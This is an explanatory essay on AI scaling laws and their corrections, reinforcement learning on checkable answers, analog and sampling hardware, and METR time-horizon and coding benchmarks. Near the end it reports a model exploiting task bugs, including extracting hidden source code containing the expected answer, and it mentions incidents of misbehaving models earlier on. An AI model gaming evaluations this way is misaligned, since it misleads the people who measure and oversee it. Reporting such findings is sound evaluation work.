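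Jared Kaplan and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, published the best-known version, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, in 2020. They reported exponents of 0.076 for weights and 0.095 for data, and some of their trends held while compute grew more than ten-millionfold. The network's shape mattered little, as *Scaling laws*, a set of University of Maryland lecture slides, also notes. A deep, narrow network did about as well as a shallow, wide one with the same number of weights.

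For compute, the exponent was about 0.05 if model size and data grew in the best proportion. Reducing the loss by 10 per cent therefore takes 0.9^(−20), or 8.2, times the compute. A second 10 per cent reduction takes another factor of 8.2, or 68 in total, and halving the loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times the compute. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) describes this steep requirement as the less impressive side of scaling. Developers have nevertheless met it for a decade, and at the fourfold yearly growth of the largest training runs, a 10 per cent reduction takes about 18 months.

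### How to divide the compute

Training takes roughly 6 operations per weight per token, two to compute the prediction and four to work out the corrections. With a fixed compute budget, a larger model must therefore be trained on less text. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most of any increase in compute should go into model size. Their exponents of 0.73 for model size and 0.27 for text imply that a hundredfold increase in compute should be spent on a model 29 times as large, trained on only 3.5 times as much text.

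In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and reached a different answer in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They found that size and data should grow equally, so a hundredfold budget should pay for ten times as many weights and ten times as many tokens. One of their three methods was to fit the formula

*L* = *E* + *A* / *N*^*α* + *B* / *D*^*β*

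where *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain with infinite weights and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra loss due to a finite model, and the third is the extra loss due to finite data.

In *Chinchilla scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) give the corrected constants *E* = 1.8172, *A* = 482.01, *α* = 0.3478, *B* = 2085.43 and *β* = 0.3658. Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann's group built to test its result, has 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The size term is 482.01 / 5,915 = 0.081, and the data term is 2085.43 / 27,737 = 0.075. The predicted loss is 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075, or about 1.97. The last column of this table shows the results of the same calculation for other models.

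| Model | Weights | Tokens | Tokens per weight | Operations | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²³ | 2.01 |
| Gopher (2021) | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10²³ | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.97 |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 | 7.2 × 10²³ | 2.02 |

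The formula describes DeepMind's training text and tokens, so the figures for GPT-3 and Llama only compare the models as if they had used the same text and tokens. Chinchilla took about as much computation to train as Gopher, DeepMind's earlier model, and has a quarter of the weights, but it beat Gopher on most tests. On MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.5 per cent and Gopher scored 60.

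Hoffmann's rule minimises only training compute. Meta gave its small Llama model over ninety times as much text per weight as the rule recommends. According to *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?* (2026), developers do this because a popular model answers hundreds of millions of requests a day. In the table, Llama needs more than twice GPT-3's training compute to reach about the same loss, but it uses only about a twentieth as much compute to produce each token.

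### Corrections to the curves

Kaplan's and Hoffmann's groups had asked the same question and given very different answers. In 2026 Diogo Almeida, who had worked on training methods at OpenAI, attributed the difference to a bug in a post called *Scaling Laws, Honestly*. According to 新智元's *OpenAI塌房！Scaling law原作曝bug，万亿算力全白烧*, an excited Chinese news account, he argued that Kaplan's group gave all its models about 130 billion tokens, whatever their size, and reduced the learning rate almost to zero towards the end of training. The learning rate sets the size of each correction to the weights. When it approaches zero, the loss stops falling, and a model that could still learn from more text appears to have finished learning. Almeida wrote that he had missed the problem himself, and he asked for a correction note on the original paper.

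He is right that the training method distorted the curve, but experiments don't support the specific cause he gives. *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?* describes two replications from 2024. Porian and colleagues reproduced Kaplan's result and then removed its causes one by one. They found that Kaplan's group left the output layer out of its compute count, raised the learning rate too slowly at the start of training for small models, and didn't tune other training settings separately for each model size. Fitting the learning-rate decay to the length of each run made little difference, and even a constant learning rate gave Hoffmann's result. Pearce and Song traced much of the gap between Kaplan's and Hoffmann's results to not counting the weights that represent the vocabulary, which make up a large share of a small model.

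The corrected formula suggests that, with the best split between weights and tokens, OpenAI could have reached GPT-3's loss with about 40 per cent less compute, and DeepMind could have reached Gopher's with about half. The extra compute was expensive, but most of the money did go towards lowering the loss. The waste therefore appears much smaller than 新智元 claimed in its headline, which said a trillion dollars' worth of compute had been burned for nothing.

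Hoffmann's paper needed correcting too. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered the data from its published plots and found that the formula fitted them badly. Margins of error as narrow as those reported would have required hundreds of thousands of training runs, but Hoffmann's group had done about 400. The formula also contradicted the results of the paper's other two methods. The group had averaged a quantity instead of summing it, which made the fitting software stop too early.

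For Chinchilla's compute budget, the constants as first published, with exponents rounded to two decimals, give an optimal model of about 32 billion weights trained on 3 trillion tokens, or 93 tokens per weight. The corrected constants give 73 billion weights and 18 tokens per weight, very close to the model DeepMind built. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) finds that Hoffmann's main results hold up.

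These episodes are to be expected with fitted curves. No theory predicted the exponents, and they changed when researchers counted weights differently or tuned the small models better. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) surveyed more than 50 papers on scaling laws and found that many omit details needed to reproduce the fit. A law that has held over a millionfold increase in compute is good evidence about the next tenfold increase but much weaker evidence about the next millionfold.

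### Training on checkable answers

Scaling laws of this kind describe pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Since 2024, developers have also used large amounts of compute for reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as math problems with known results or code with tests. The model attempts each problem several times, the program checks each attempt, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

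For example, if two of eight attempts are right and a right answer scores 1, the average score is 0.25. In a simple version of the method, training raises the probability of each right attempt in proportion to 0.75, its margin above the average, and lowers that of each wrong one in proportion to 0.25. If all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing, so it has to succeed occasionally before it can improve. This is one reason reinforcement learning works better after extensive pretraining.

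In January 2025, DeepSeek reported training a model called R1-Zero in this way, with no human examples of reasoning. During training, its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong secondary-school students, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. Its answers also grew much longer, because attempts that reasoned at length succeeded more often.

A model can also use more compute by writing longer answers or making repeated attempts. When R1-Zero answered each question many times and gave the most frequent answer, its accuracy rose further, to 86.7 per cent. If a checker is available when the model answers, as with a computer-checked proof, only one attempt has to succeed. A model that succeeds on one attempt in ten has a 65 per cent chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts, and a chance above 99.99 per cent in a hundred.

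Jared Kaplan, now at Anthropic, published a comparison in December 2026 that shows how much the newer methods add. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have about the same pretraining loss, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on a combined measure of capability, according to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's gain to reinforcement learning.

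*AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on an index the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of models trained to reason at length. The timing is weak evidence that this training caused the faster growth, but Kaplan's comparison of models with similar pretraining also supports that explanation.

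Reinforcement learning can give a model less feedback for its compute than pretraining does. Pretraining supplies a correction at every token, while a reinforcement learning attempt may require generating 10,000 tokens to get a single mark of right or wrong.

Pretraining is still improving, although many people suspected it had stopped. In November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models on code from its own software that it had kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, concludes from the same data that pretraining has not plateaued. However, the measurements cover only one company's models and one kind of text, and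 better algorithms, which also lower loss, may explain part of the speed-up.

### Loss and skill

A language model's loss is hard to relate to the abilities people buy it for. Gopher's predicted loss of 2.00 means that it gives the correct next token a probability of about 13.5 per cent on average (a geometric average), and Chinchilla's predicted loss of 1.97 means about 13.9 per cent. It's hard to see from this small difference why Chinchilla answers 7 or 8 more questions in a hundred correctly than Gopher.

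A model's average prediction error can hide large gains on the few tokens that require knowledge or reasoning, because most tokens are either easy or unpredictable whatever the model knows. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, describes most of modern AI as ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor. Prediction is equivalent to compression, because a program can store probable tokens in fewer bits, and Pachocki regards better compression as the main source of surprising new abilities.

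But loss doesn't show which abilities will appear. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when OpenAI's measure falls to between 0.68 and 0.70, and adds that he doesn't know what they will be. Smooth progress can also look sudden. If a model has an independent 80 per cent chance of getting each digit of a ten-digit answer right, it gets the whole answer right 11 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per digit, that rises to 90 per cent. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many gains look abrupt because tests give no credit for nearly correct answers.

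OpenAI's models are evidence both for and against using loss to predict skill. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137 to o3's 149, so ranking them by loss would give the wrong order. But GPT-4.5 also has a lower loss than GPT-4o and scores 10 points higher, and neither had o3's training in long reasoning. Lower loss did go with more skill when the later training was similar. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) argues that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but leaves out what reinforcement learning adds.

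Comparisons between companies are even less reliable, as Davidmanheim points out, because companies split text into tokens differently. If a model gives a word a probability of 25 per cent and the word is one token, the loss is 1.39. If another model gives the same word the same probability but splits it into two tokens, its average loss per token is 0.69, even though it predicts the word no better.

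### The supply of text

If data must grow as fast as the model, as Hoffmann's rule requires, developers will eventually run out of it, a problem that Kaplan's rule had not raised. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the stock of usable public text written by people is about 300 trillion tokens, with a plausible range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to exhaust it sometime between 2026 and 2032. DeepSeek's V4 models already used about a tenth of the estimated 300 trillion tokens.

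The corrected Hoffmann formula suggests that this limit is less severe than it sounds. At 20 tokens per weight, 300 trillion tokens are enough for a model with 15 trillion weights, about five times the size of Kimi K3. The formula's term for finite data would then be 0.011, compared with 0.075 for Chinchilla. This extrapolates far beyond the models that Hoffmann's group trained. It also assumes that the last trillion tokens are as useful as the first, although developers filter out a good deal of web text because it is less useful.

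Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that training on the same text up to about four times is nearly as good as training on new text. After that, the benefit of repetition shrinks predictably. According to the lecture notes *Scaling Laws*, extra compute is eventually more useful for training a larger model than for another pass through the data. Images and video add to the supply of training data, and power laws hold for them too, though a model may learn less about reasoning from a video than from a textbook.

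Models can generate new training text, but its usefulness depends on how well it is filtered. A model trained repeatedly on its own unfiltered output tends to lose the rarer parts of the original data. Reinforcement learning avoids this where a checker can reject wrong answers, and only compute then limits the number of attempts. It still requires tasks, and good tasks are hard to build. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and that flaws in some of them appear to have contributed to recent incidents in which its models misbehaved.

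## The case for analog and random hardware

ADALINE's operator set each weight by turning a knob. In 1960 Widrow replaced the knobs with memistors, small electroplating cells with three terminals. A current of a few milliamperes through the third terminal plated copper onto the resistor between the other two, which could lower the resistance from 100 ohms to 1 ohm in about ten seconds. The copper stayed when the current stopped, so the cell stored the weight setting.

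A digital computer stores a weight as digits in memory and has to send them to a separate circuit for each multiplication. A memistor stores the weight and multiplies by it in the same device. Supporters of analog hardware think digital machines waste most of their energy by separating storage from multiplication. Memistors were never widely used because they were plating cells, which manufacturers couldn't produce with the methods they used for integrated circuits, but other adjustable resistors have replaced them.

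### Multiplying with a grid of resistors

By Ohm's law, the current through a resistor is the voltage across it divided by its resistance. By Kirchhoff's current law, currents that flow into the same wire add up. Suppose two input wires cross two output wires, with a resistor at each crossing, and a circuit holds the output wires at zero volts.

| Input voltage | Current into wire A | Current into wire B |
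|---|---|---|
| 0.1 volts | 0.2 mA, through 500 ohms | 0.1 mA, through 1,000 ohms |
| 0.2 volts | 1.0 mA, through 200 ohms | 0.8 mA, through 250 ohms |
| Total | 1.2 mA | 0.9 mA |

The weights here are conductances. A conductance is 1 divided by a resistance, so the 500-ohm resistor has a weight of 2 milliamperes per volt. The grid has computed

2 × 0.1 + 5 × 0.2 = 1.2

1 × 0.1 + 4 × 0.2 = 0.9

This is the product of a two-by-two matrix and a vector, and each output is a weighted sum like ADALINE's. Resistance can't be negative, so designers can give each weight two resistors and subtract one current from the other. A grid with 1,000 wires in each direction does a million multiplications in the time the currents take to settle, without moving the weights.

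### Mead's energy count

In *Neuromorphic Electronic Systems* (1990), the Caltech engineer Carver Mead compared the energy use of chips and brains. A microprocessor of the time did about 10 million operations a second on 1 watt, which is 10⁻⁷ joules per operation. Mead estimated that the brain's synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, perform about 10¹⁶ operations a second on a few watts. Each operation would then use about 10⁻¹⁶ joules, a billionth as much.

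He attributed the inefficiency to how transistors were wired and used. Switching one took only about a millionth of the energy of a digital operation. Charging the wires between transistors accounted for a factor of 100, and switching about 10,000 transistors for each operation accounted for the remaining factor of 10,000. A single transistor responds smoothly to voltage, but digital designers reduce this response to a 1 or a 0 and then need thousands of transistors arranged in "AND and OR gates to reinvent the multiply".

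Mead wanted circuits that compute with the smooth response itself, and called them neuromorphic. His example was Misha Mahowald's silicon retina, which uses no digital arithmetic. A network of resistors links each light sensor to its six neighbours, and the voltage at each point settles at a weighted average of the light nearby. The output is the difference between this average and the light at that point, so it is almost zero for an evenly lit wall and larger at an edge.

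Mead expected digital chips to improve by only another factor of 100 before they reached physical limits. A digital machine that matched the brain's rate of processing would then still need 10 megawatts. Stanford's *Our Technology* calls his forecast correct for the energy per computer instruction, but the forecast looks much too pessimistic for the arithmetic of neural networks. *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization* (Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues, 2025) credits the latest graphics chips with up to 4.5 trillion 8-bit operations a second per watt. At that rate, about 2 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, 10¹⁶ operations a second need about 2 kilowatts. The comparison is loose, because an 8-bit operation does less than the operations Mead counted, and nobody knows how many 8-bit operations one nerve pulse is worth. Still, the brain's advantage by this count is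 now in the thousands rather than the millions.

### Dyson, Hinton and mortal computation

In *The Third Law*, the historian George Dyson (2019) illustrates the difference between digital and analog computing with two ways to find the middle of a road. The digital method measures the width and halves the number, to the nearest unit. The analog method stretches a string across the road and folds it in half, which requires no units, though a real string stretches slightly. Dyson argues that analog systems keep their complexity in the pattern of connections rather than in code, and that they can tolerate errors that a digital machine has to correct at every step. He cites brains as proof that such systems can be intelligent.

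In *Analog...The Revolution That Dares Not Speak Its Name*, a shorter essay for the website Edge, he suspects that digital computers may one day think, but "only by growing up to become analog computers, first". He allows such an analog computer to run as a higher-level process on digital parts. A language model might then already qualify, since it computes with graded weights, and his claim would be no reason to build analog chips. Digital chips can approximate continuous quantities as finely as a task requires and can produce random numbers, so the practical case for analog hardware is about efficiency.

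The same digital weights can run on any suitable machine, so they survive if one machine breaks. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton (2023), who helped make backpropagation widely known, suggested abandoning this separation of software from hardware for machines that learn. They could then save energy by using very low-power analog circuits and exploiting the peculiarities of each device. Hinton had named this approach mortal computation in 2022. Kleiner (2024), in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*, quotes his explanation that the learned weights "are only useful for that specific hardware instance", so the computation dies with the hardware.

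For example, one resistor in the gardener's threshold unit might pass only 80 per cent of the current it should. Training on that device makes up for the fault by raising the setting from 0.5 to 0.625, without anyone needing to know about the fault. If she copies the setting to an accurate device, the weight there will be a quarter too strong.

Backpropagation is awkward on analog hardware because it needs the slope of every unit's response, and nobody has measured the slopes of billions of slightly different parts. A machine could nudge one weight at a time and keep the changes that reduce the error, but a billion weights would take a billion trials per round. Hinton proposed the forward-forward algorithm, which runs the network once on real data and once on made-up data. Each layer adjusts its own weights to respond strongly to the real data and weakly to the made-up data, so no error has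 to travel backwards. *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) notes that many brain-inspired learning methods suit analog hardware but don't necessarily compete with backpropagation on digital chips.

Kleiner also offers a more modest reading, in which mortal computation is ordinary computation whose details an outside programmer doesn't fully know. If this is right, engineers could make the weights portable by measuring the device well enough.

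### Reliable results from unreliable parts

Low-power parts make mistakes, and von Neumann warned in his 1948 lecture that one mistake can ruin a long calculation. In his 1952 lectures, published in 1956 as *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, he showed how to get reliable results anyway.

The simplest method is to build three copies of a machine and take a majority vote. Suppose each copy is wrong 10 per cent of the time, independently of the others. All three are wrong with probability 0.1³ = 0.001, and exactly two are wrong with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 0.027, so the vote is wrong 2.8 per cent of the time. The part that counts the votes can also fail. If it reverses the result 1 per cent of the time, the chance of a wrong answer is

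0.01 + (1 − 2 × 0.01) × 0.028 = 0.037

A vote among three of these groups lowers the error to 1.4 per cent. More rounds can't get it below about 1.03 per cent, because the final voting part itself fails 1 per cent of the time. If the voting parts fail more than one time in six, repeated voting makes the output worse until it is no better than a coin toss.

Voting also triples the number of parts with every step of a calculation. Von Neumann calculated that a chain of 160 steps would need about 2 × 10⁷⁶ parts, more than his figure for the electrons in the universe. He therefore proposed sending each signal along a bundle of wires. The bundle means "yes" if at least 93 per cent of the wires are on and "no" if at most 7 per cent are. After each operation, extra parts push the share of wires that are on back towards 100 per cent or zero.

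A computer of 2,500 vacuum tubes, with parts that fail once in 200 operations, would need bundles of 14,000 wires to run for eight hours between errors. This would take 42,000 times as many parts, or about 100 million tubes. Von Neumann considered this impractical with the technology of his time, but not unreasonable for the tiny components of the nervous system. He warned that the brain probably works on different principles, since it mixes digital and analog processes freely and seems to use much shorter chains of operations.

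His figures measure the overhead of running exact logic on noisy parts. A neural network may need less, because a small error in a weighted sum often doesn't change the network's answer.

### Drawing random samples from noise

Noise can be useful to programs that need randomness. Electrons in any warm conductor move at random and produce a small fluctuating voltage. A circuit can amplify this voltage and output 1 whenever it is above a threshold. If the amplified noise follows a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1 volt, setting the threshold at −0.74 volts makes 77 per cent of the outputs 1, which matches the probability that the seed company's letter was a complaint. A digital chip would have to compute a random-looking number and check whether it is below 0.77, which takes many more transistors.

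Most useful samples involve many variables that depend on one another. Suppose two neighbouring dots in a picture are each black half the time but have the same colour 90 per cent of the time. Two noisy circuits can produce such pairs by taking turns, each reading the other's colour and copying it 90 per cent of the time. A large network of such circuits can generate a whole picture the same way, and the wiring between them serves as the weights.

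The American start-up Extropic is building hardware whose inputs set the shape of a probability distribution and whose outputs are samples from it, as its *TSU 101* (2025) describes. Such hardware wouldn't help much with today's language models, which make only one random draw for each token, after billions of multiplications. Eliminating the computation needed for that draw would leave the total almost unchanged. The hardware can be useful only if somebody redesigns the model so that sampling makes up most of the computation.

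Diffusion models learn to remove noise from pictures in small steps, then make new pictures by applying those steps to pure noise. In *An efficient probabilistic hardware architecture for diffusion-like models*, Jelinčič, Lockwood and colleagues (2025) proposed a computer for Extropic, built entirely from transistors, that carries out such steps by sampling.

### Measured and projected savings

Mead (2022), in *Neuromorphic Engineering*, estimated that an analog chip could run a network with a trillion weights on one ten-thousandth of the power a digital chip would need. The analog chip would store each weight as electric charge in a cell like those of flash memory and measure about 3 centimetres on each side. Nobody has built such a chip, and measured power savings are far smaller.

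IBM researchers built and tested a chip that stores weights in phase-change memory, a material whose resistance depends on how much of it has crystallised, and reported the results in *An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription* (2023). With more than 45 million weights spread over five chips, the system transcribed speech almost as accurately as the digital version of the network. The researchers measured up to 12.4 trillion operations a second per watt, less than three times the 4.5 trillion that Kalinin and colleagues give for graphics chips. The two figures are for different precisions and manufacturing generations, so the ratio is only a rough guide.

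Large language models ought to benefit more, because fetching weights from memory now limits them more than arithmetic does, as *Analog in-memory computing for large language model inference* explains. But they are sensitive to noise. Büchel, Chalas and colleagues (2025), in *Analog Foundation Models*, found that ordinary language models on analog hardware can't match digital versions with 4-bit weights. After further training to prepare them for the noise, two small models, Phi-3-mini and the 1-billion-weight version of Llama 3.2, did about as well as the 4-bit digital versions. *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (2026) aims for accurate results without this retraining.

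Li, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware*, leave the original weights fixed and train a small set of added ones. An analog device can hold only a limited number of levels, so their method adds up small corrections until the total is large enough to store. The method improved models of up to 8 billion weights in simulations of noisy hardware.

A language model that writes one token at a time can't take back a mistake, and every later token builds on it. If noise spoils one token in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one spoiled token. Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Autoregression*, therefore tested diffusion language models, which start from a masked text and revise it over several steps. In simulations with noise measured on real chips, these models degraded less, and more steps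 brought their results closer to the noise-free ones. The extra steps take time and energy, which offsets part of the saving.

Kalinin and colleagues describe a Microsoft optical computer that multiplies with light. The brightness of 16 tiny lamps represents the inputs, a screen of adjustable pixels dims each beam according to a weight, and detectors add up the light. Analog electronics then apply a tanh function and send the result back to the lamps. Each round takes about 20 nanoseconds, and the signal usually settles after about nine rounds.

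The machine has 256 weights, or 4,096 when it runs 16 small networks one after another. It recognised roughly 95 to 98 per cent of handwritten digits and 86 to 89 per cent of small pictures of clothing. These are easy tests by current standards, and ordinary digital layers before and after the optical part did much of the processing. In the 256-weight version, those layers held about 12,700 weights, some fifty times as many as the optics.

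Microsoft's researchers trained the network on a digital model of the machine and then transferred the weights. The machine gave the same answer as the model for 99.8 per cent of the test pictures. This method is the opposite of mortal computation, and the result supports the view that weights can be transferred to a device if it is measured well enough, at least for a device this small.

Research on sampling hardware is at an earlier stage. *Thermodynamic Computing System for AI Applications* (2023) presents a working analog machine that draws samples from bell curves and solves matrix algebra problems. Extropic's *Thermodynamic Hardware* reports that the company's first prototype, from early 2025, draws samples from simple distributions. *Generative thermodynamic computing* (2025) produces digits from noise in a digital simulation of the proposed machine. *Thermodynamic Diffusion Inference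 with Minimal Digital Conditioning* (2026) calculates a ten-million-fold energy saving for a full-size image generator and concludes that "the remaining work is engineering", though that work is substantial.

| System | What people have built | Claimed efficiency | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM's speech chips | Five chips with 45 million weights | 12.4 trillion operations a second per watt | Measurement |
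| Optical computer, Kalinin and colleagues | A machine with 256 weights | 500 trillion operations a second per watt | Projection for 100 million weights |
| Sampling computer, Jelinčič and colleagues | Prototype chips that draw simple samples | 10,000 times less energy than a graphics chip | Analysis of a design, for a simple image test |
| Flash-memory chip, Mead | Much smaller arrays | 10,000 times less power than a digital chip | Estimate for a trillion weights |
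| Image generator, *Thermodynamic Diffusion Inference with Minimal Digital Conditioning* | No hardware | 10 million times less energy | Theory |

Kalinin and colleagues hope to reach 2 billion weights with 1,000 optical modules. Kimi K3 has 1,400 times as many.

### The digital reply

In the 2022 article, Mead also acknowledges the drawback that errors build up in a chain of analog circuits, whereas a digital circuit restores each signal to a clean 0 or 1 at every step. If each analog stage can add an error of 0.01, the total after 100 stages can reach 1. Mead therefore expects that a practical machine would have to restore its signals every few layers.

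The optical computer avoids some of this problem because its loop pulls the signal towards a fixed value. If each round halves the existing error and adds at most 0.01, an error that starts at zero never exceeds 0.02. Most of today's networks don't settle this way, so they would need a different design to get the same protection.

Converting signals between analog and digital also uses energy. A grid with 256 wires each way does 65,536 multiplications but needs only 256 conversions on the way in and 256 on the way out, so larger grids use less conversion energy per multiplication. But their outputs are harder to read accurately. The exact sum of 256 products of 4-bit weights and 8-bit inputs can need 20 bits, or about a million levels. An 8-bit converter distinguishes only 256 levels, so it discards part of the answer, and a more precise converter uses more energy.

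Even a perfect grid of resistors improves only part of a computer. If multiplying by stored weights took 80 per cent of the computer's energy, analog hardware that did it with no energy would cut the total to one fifth. A language model also has to multiply quantities that change with every token, and a grid of fixed resistors is badly suited to that.

Loading weights into analog hardware is also slow, whereas copying a digital model is as simple as copying a file. In Mead's design, a programming machine reads each weight, adjusts it and reads it again until the value is right. At one microsecond per weight, setting a trillion weights one at a time would take more than 11 days.

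Exact copies matter even more during training. In a passage that Claremont McKenna College reproduces, Hinton explains that thousands of identical digital models can train on different data and share what they learn, which is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person. A correction that works for one analog device may be wrong for another. Mortal computation would therefore make it hard to spread training over many machines, which scaling depends on.

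Digital chips also exploit the tolerance for imprecision that makes analog hardware attractive, because weights don't need many digits. If a group of 4-bit weights shares a scale of 0.1, for example, the chip stores a weight of 0.337 as the whole number 3, which stands for 0.3. Many of these small rounding errors cancel out in a long sum, and training can make up for much of the rest. The 8-bit version of the Chinese model Qwen3.6-27B takes up 28.8 gibibytes of memory and the 16-bit version 51.8, according to *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs across Benchmarks, Reasoning Modes* (2026), so the chip has a little over half as much data to fetch. Kimi K3 uses only 4 bits per weight.

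Analog chips now have to beat low-precision digital chips, which is harder than beating the 16-bit arithmetic those chips replace. Research on analog hardware can also help digital chips. Büchel and colleagues found that training their models to handle analog noise also made them suitable for low-precision digital chips.

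## Has scaling reached human level on intellectual tasks?

As of late 2026, AI models have reached human level on some intellectual tasks but not others. The best models have solved mathematical problems that experts had failed to solve for decades, and they match or beat skilled people on many programming tasks. They are worse than people at deciding which research is worth doing, and they often need help with ordinary company work. Their abilities also come from training methods and the software around them, so a high score doesn't prove that scale alone produced it. Franco, Davoudmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Has Progressed Over 70 Years*, suspect that benchmark curves cannot show whether the recent acceleration is "a change in kind or a change in budget".

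### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures them by the length of the tasks they can finish, based on how long the tasks take people. METR first times skilled people on a set of software and research tasks. The early tasks took people between one second and 16 hours, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). Each model then attempts every task about eight times, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes, and METR fits a curve that relates the model's success to the logarithm of the human time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the task lengths at which each model's predicted success rate is 50 and 80 per cent.

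The curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / [1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*]

where *t* is the time a skilled person needs, *h* is the 50 per cent horizon and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For GPT-5, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's horizons as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 per cent and 25 minutes at 80 per cent. These two figures make *β* about 0.81, which determines the rest of the curve.

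| Time a skilled person needs | Predicted success of GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 99% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 40 hours | 9% |

A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can be trusted with two-hour jobs. If the curve holds that far out, an employer who needed GPT-5 to succeed 99 times in 100 could give it only half-minute tasks. But the model would also finish some week-long tasks, which may be useful when a failed attempt does little harm and is easy to spot.

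Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November 2026 update, that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The 50 per cent horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours, more than three working days, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, these models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same work.

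The growth rate of METR's time horizons is better established than their length in hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons while allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. But people differ considerably in how fast they work, and a consistent error as large as that difference would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3, putting the latest one anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. A known bias also makes the horizons too short, because METR averages only the successful human attempts. Accounting for the failures raises the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent.

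Equal multiples of the time horizon aren't equally hard to achieve. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. For the models, tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard as tasks that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes some of the older progress less impressive, but it hardly affects the growth since March 2025, which began above 30 minutes.

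The choice of tasks also affects the result. When METR (2026) revised its task collection in January 2026, its estimate of the recent doubling time fell from 109 days to 89, which raised the implied growth from tenfold to seventeenfold a year. Long tasks also used to be scarce. *How to game the METR plot* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on almost 60 per cent of tasks of one to two hours but got a horizon of only 59 minutes, because it failed everything in the two-to-four-hour range. That range held six samples, most from cybersecurity contests. METR has since added many more hours of work to its tests, which partly addresses this criticism.

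Cheating is a more recent difficulty. In June 2026, METR (2026) began to measure GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended heavily on how METR treated the model's attempts to exploit bugs or break the rules of a task. The model had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested on its standard set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Neither a pass nor a fail describes such an attempt well, because it breaks the rules but shows some skill at programming.

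### Code that maintainers would accept

Code can pass every test and still be unwelcome in a project, for example because it ignores the project's style or changes unrelated parts of the code. Cognition, a company that makes coding agents, built FrontierCode to measure whether a project's maintainer would accept a change into the project. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* reports that more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for the first version, based on projects they maintain, and spent over 40 hours on each task.

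In the test described in Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the model works alone from the project's code and a single reported issue. Graders then run tests that the model hasn't seen and apply criteria written by the maintainer, including whether the change breaks anything else and whether it follows the project's conventions.

Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 per cent on FrontierCode 2.0 a month after Cognition launched the benchmark in October 2026. This was the best result in Anthropic's comparison in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The benchmark's standard is what an expert maintainer would accept, and a good programmer new to the project might also fall well short of it. Models often miss this standard, but the score doesn't establish whether they are better or worse than a typical contributor.

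### Choosing experiments

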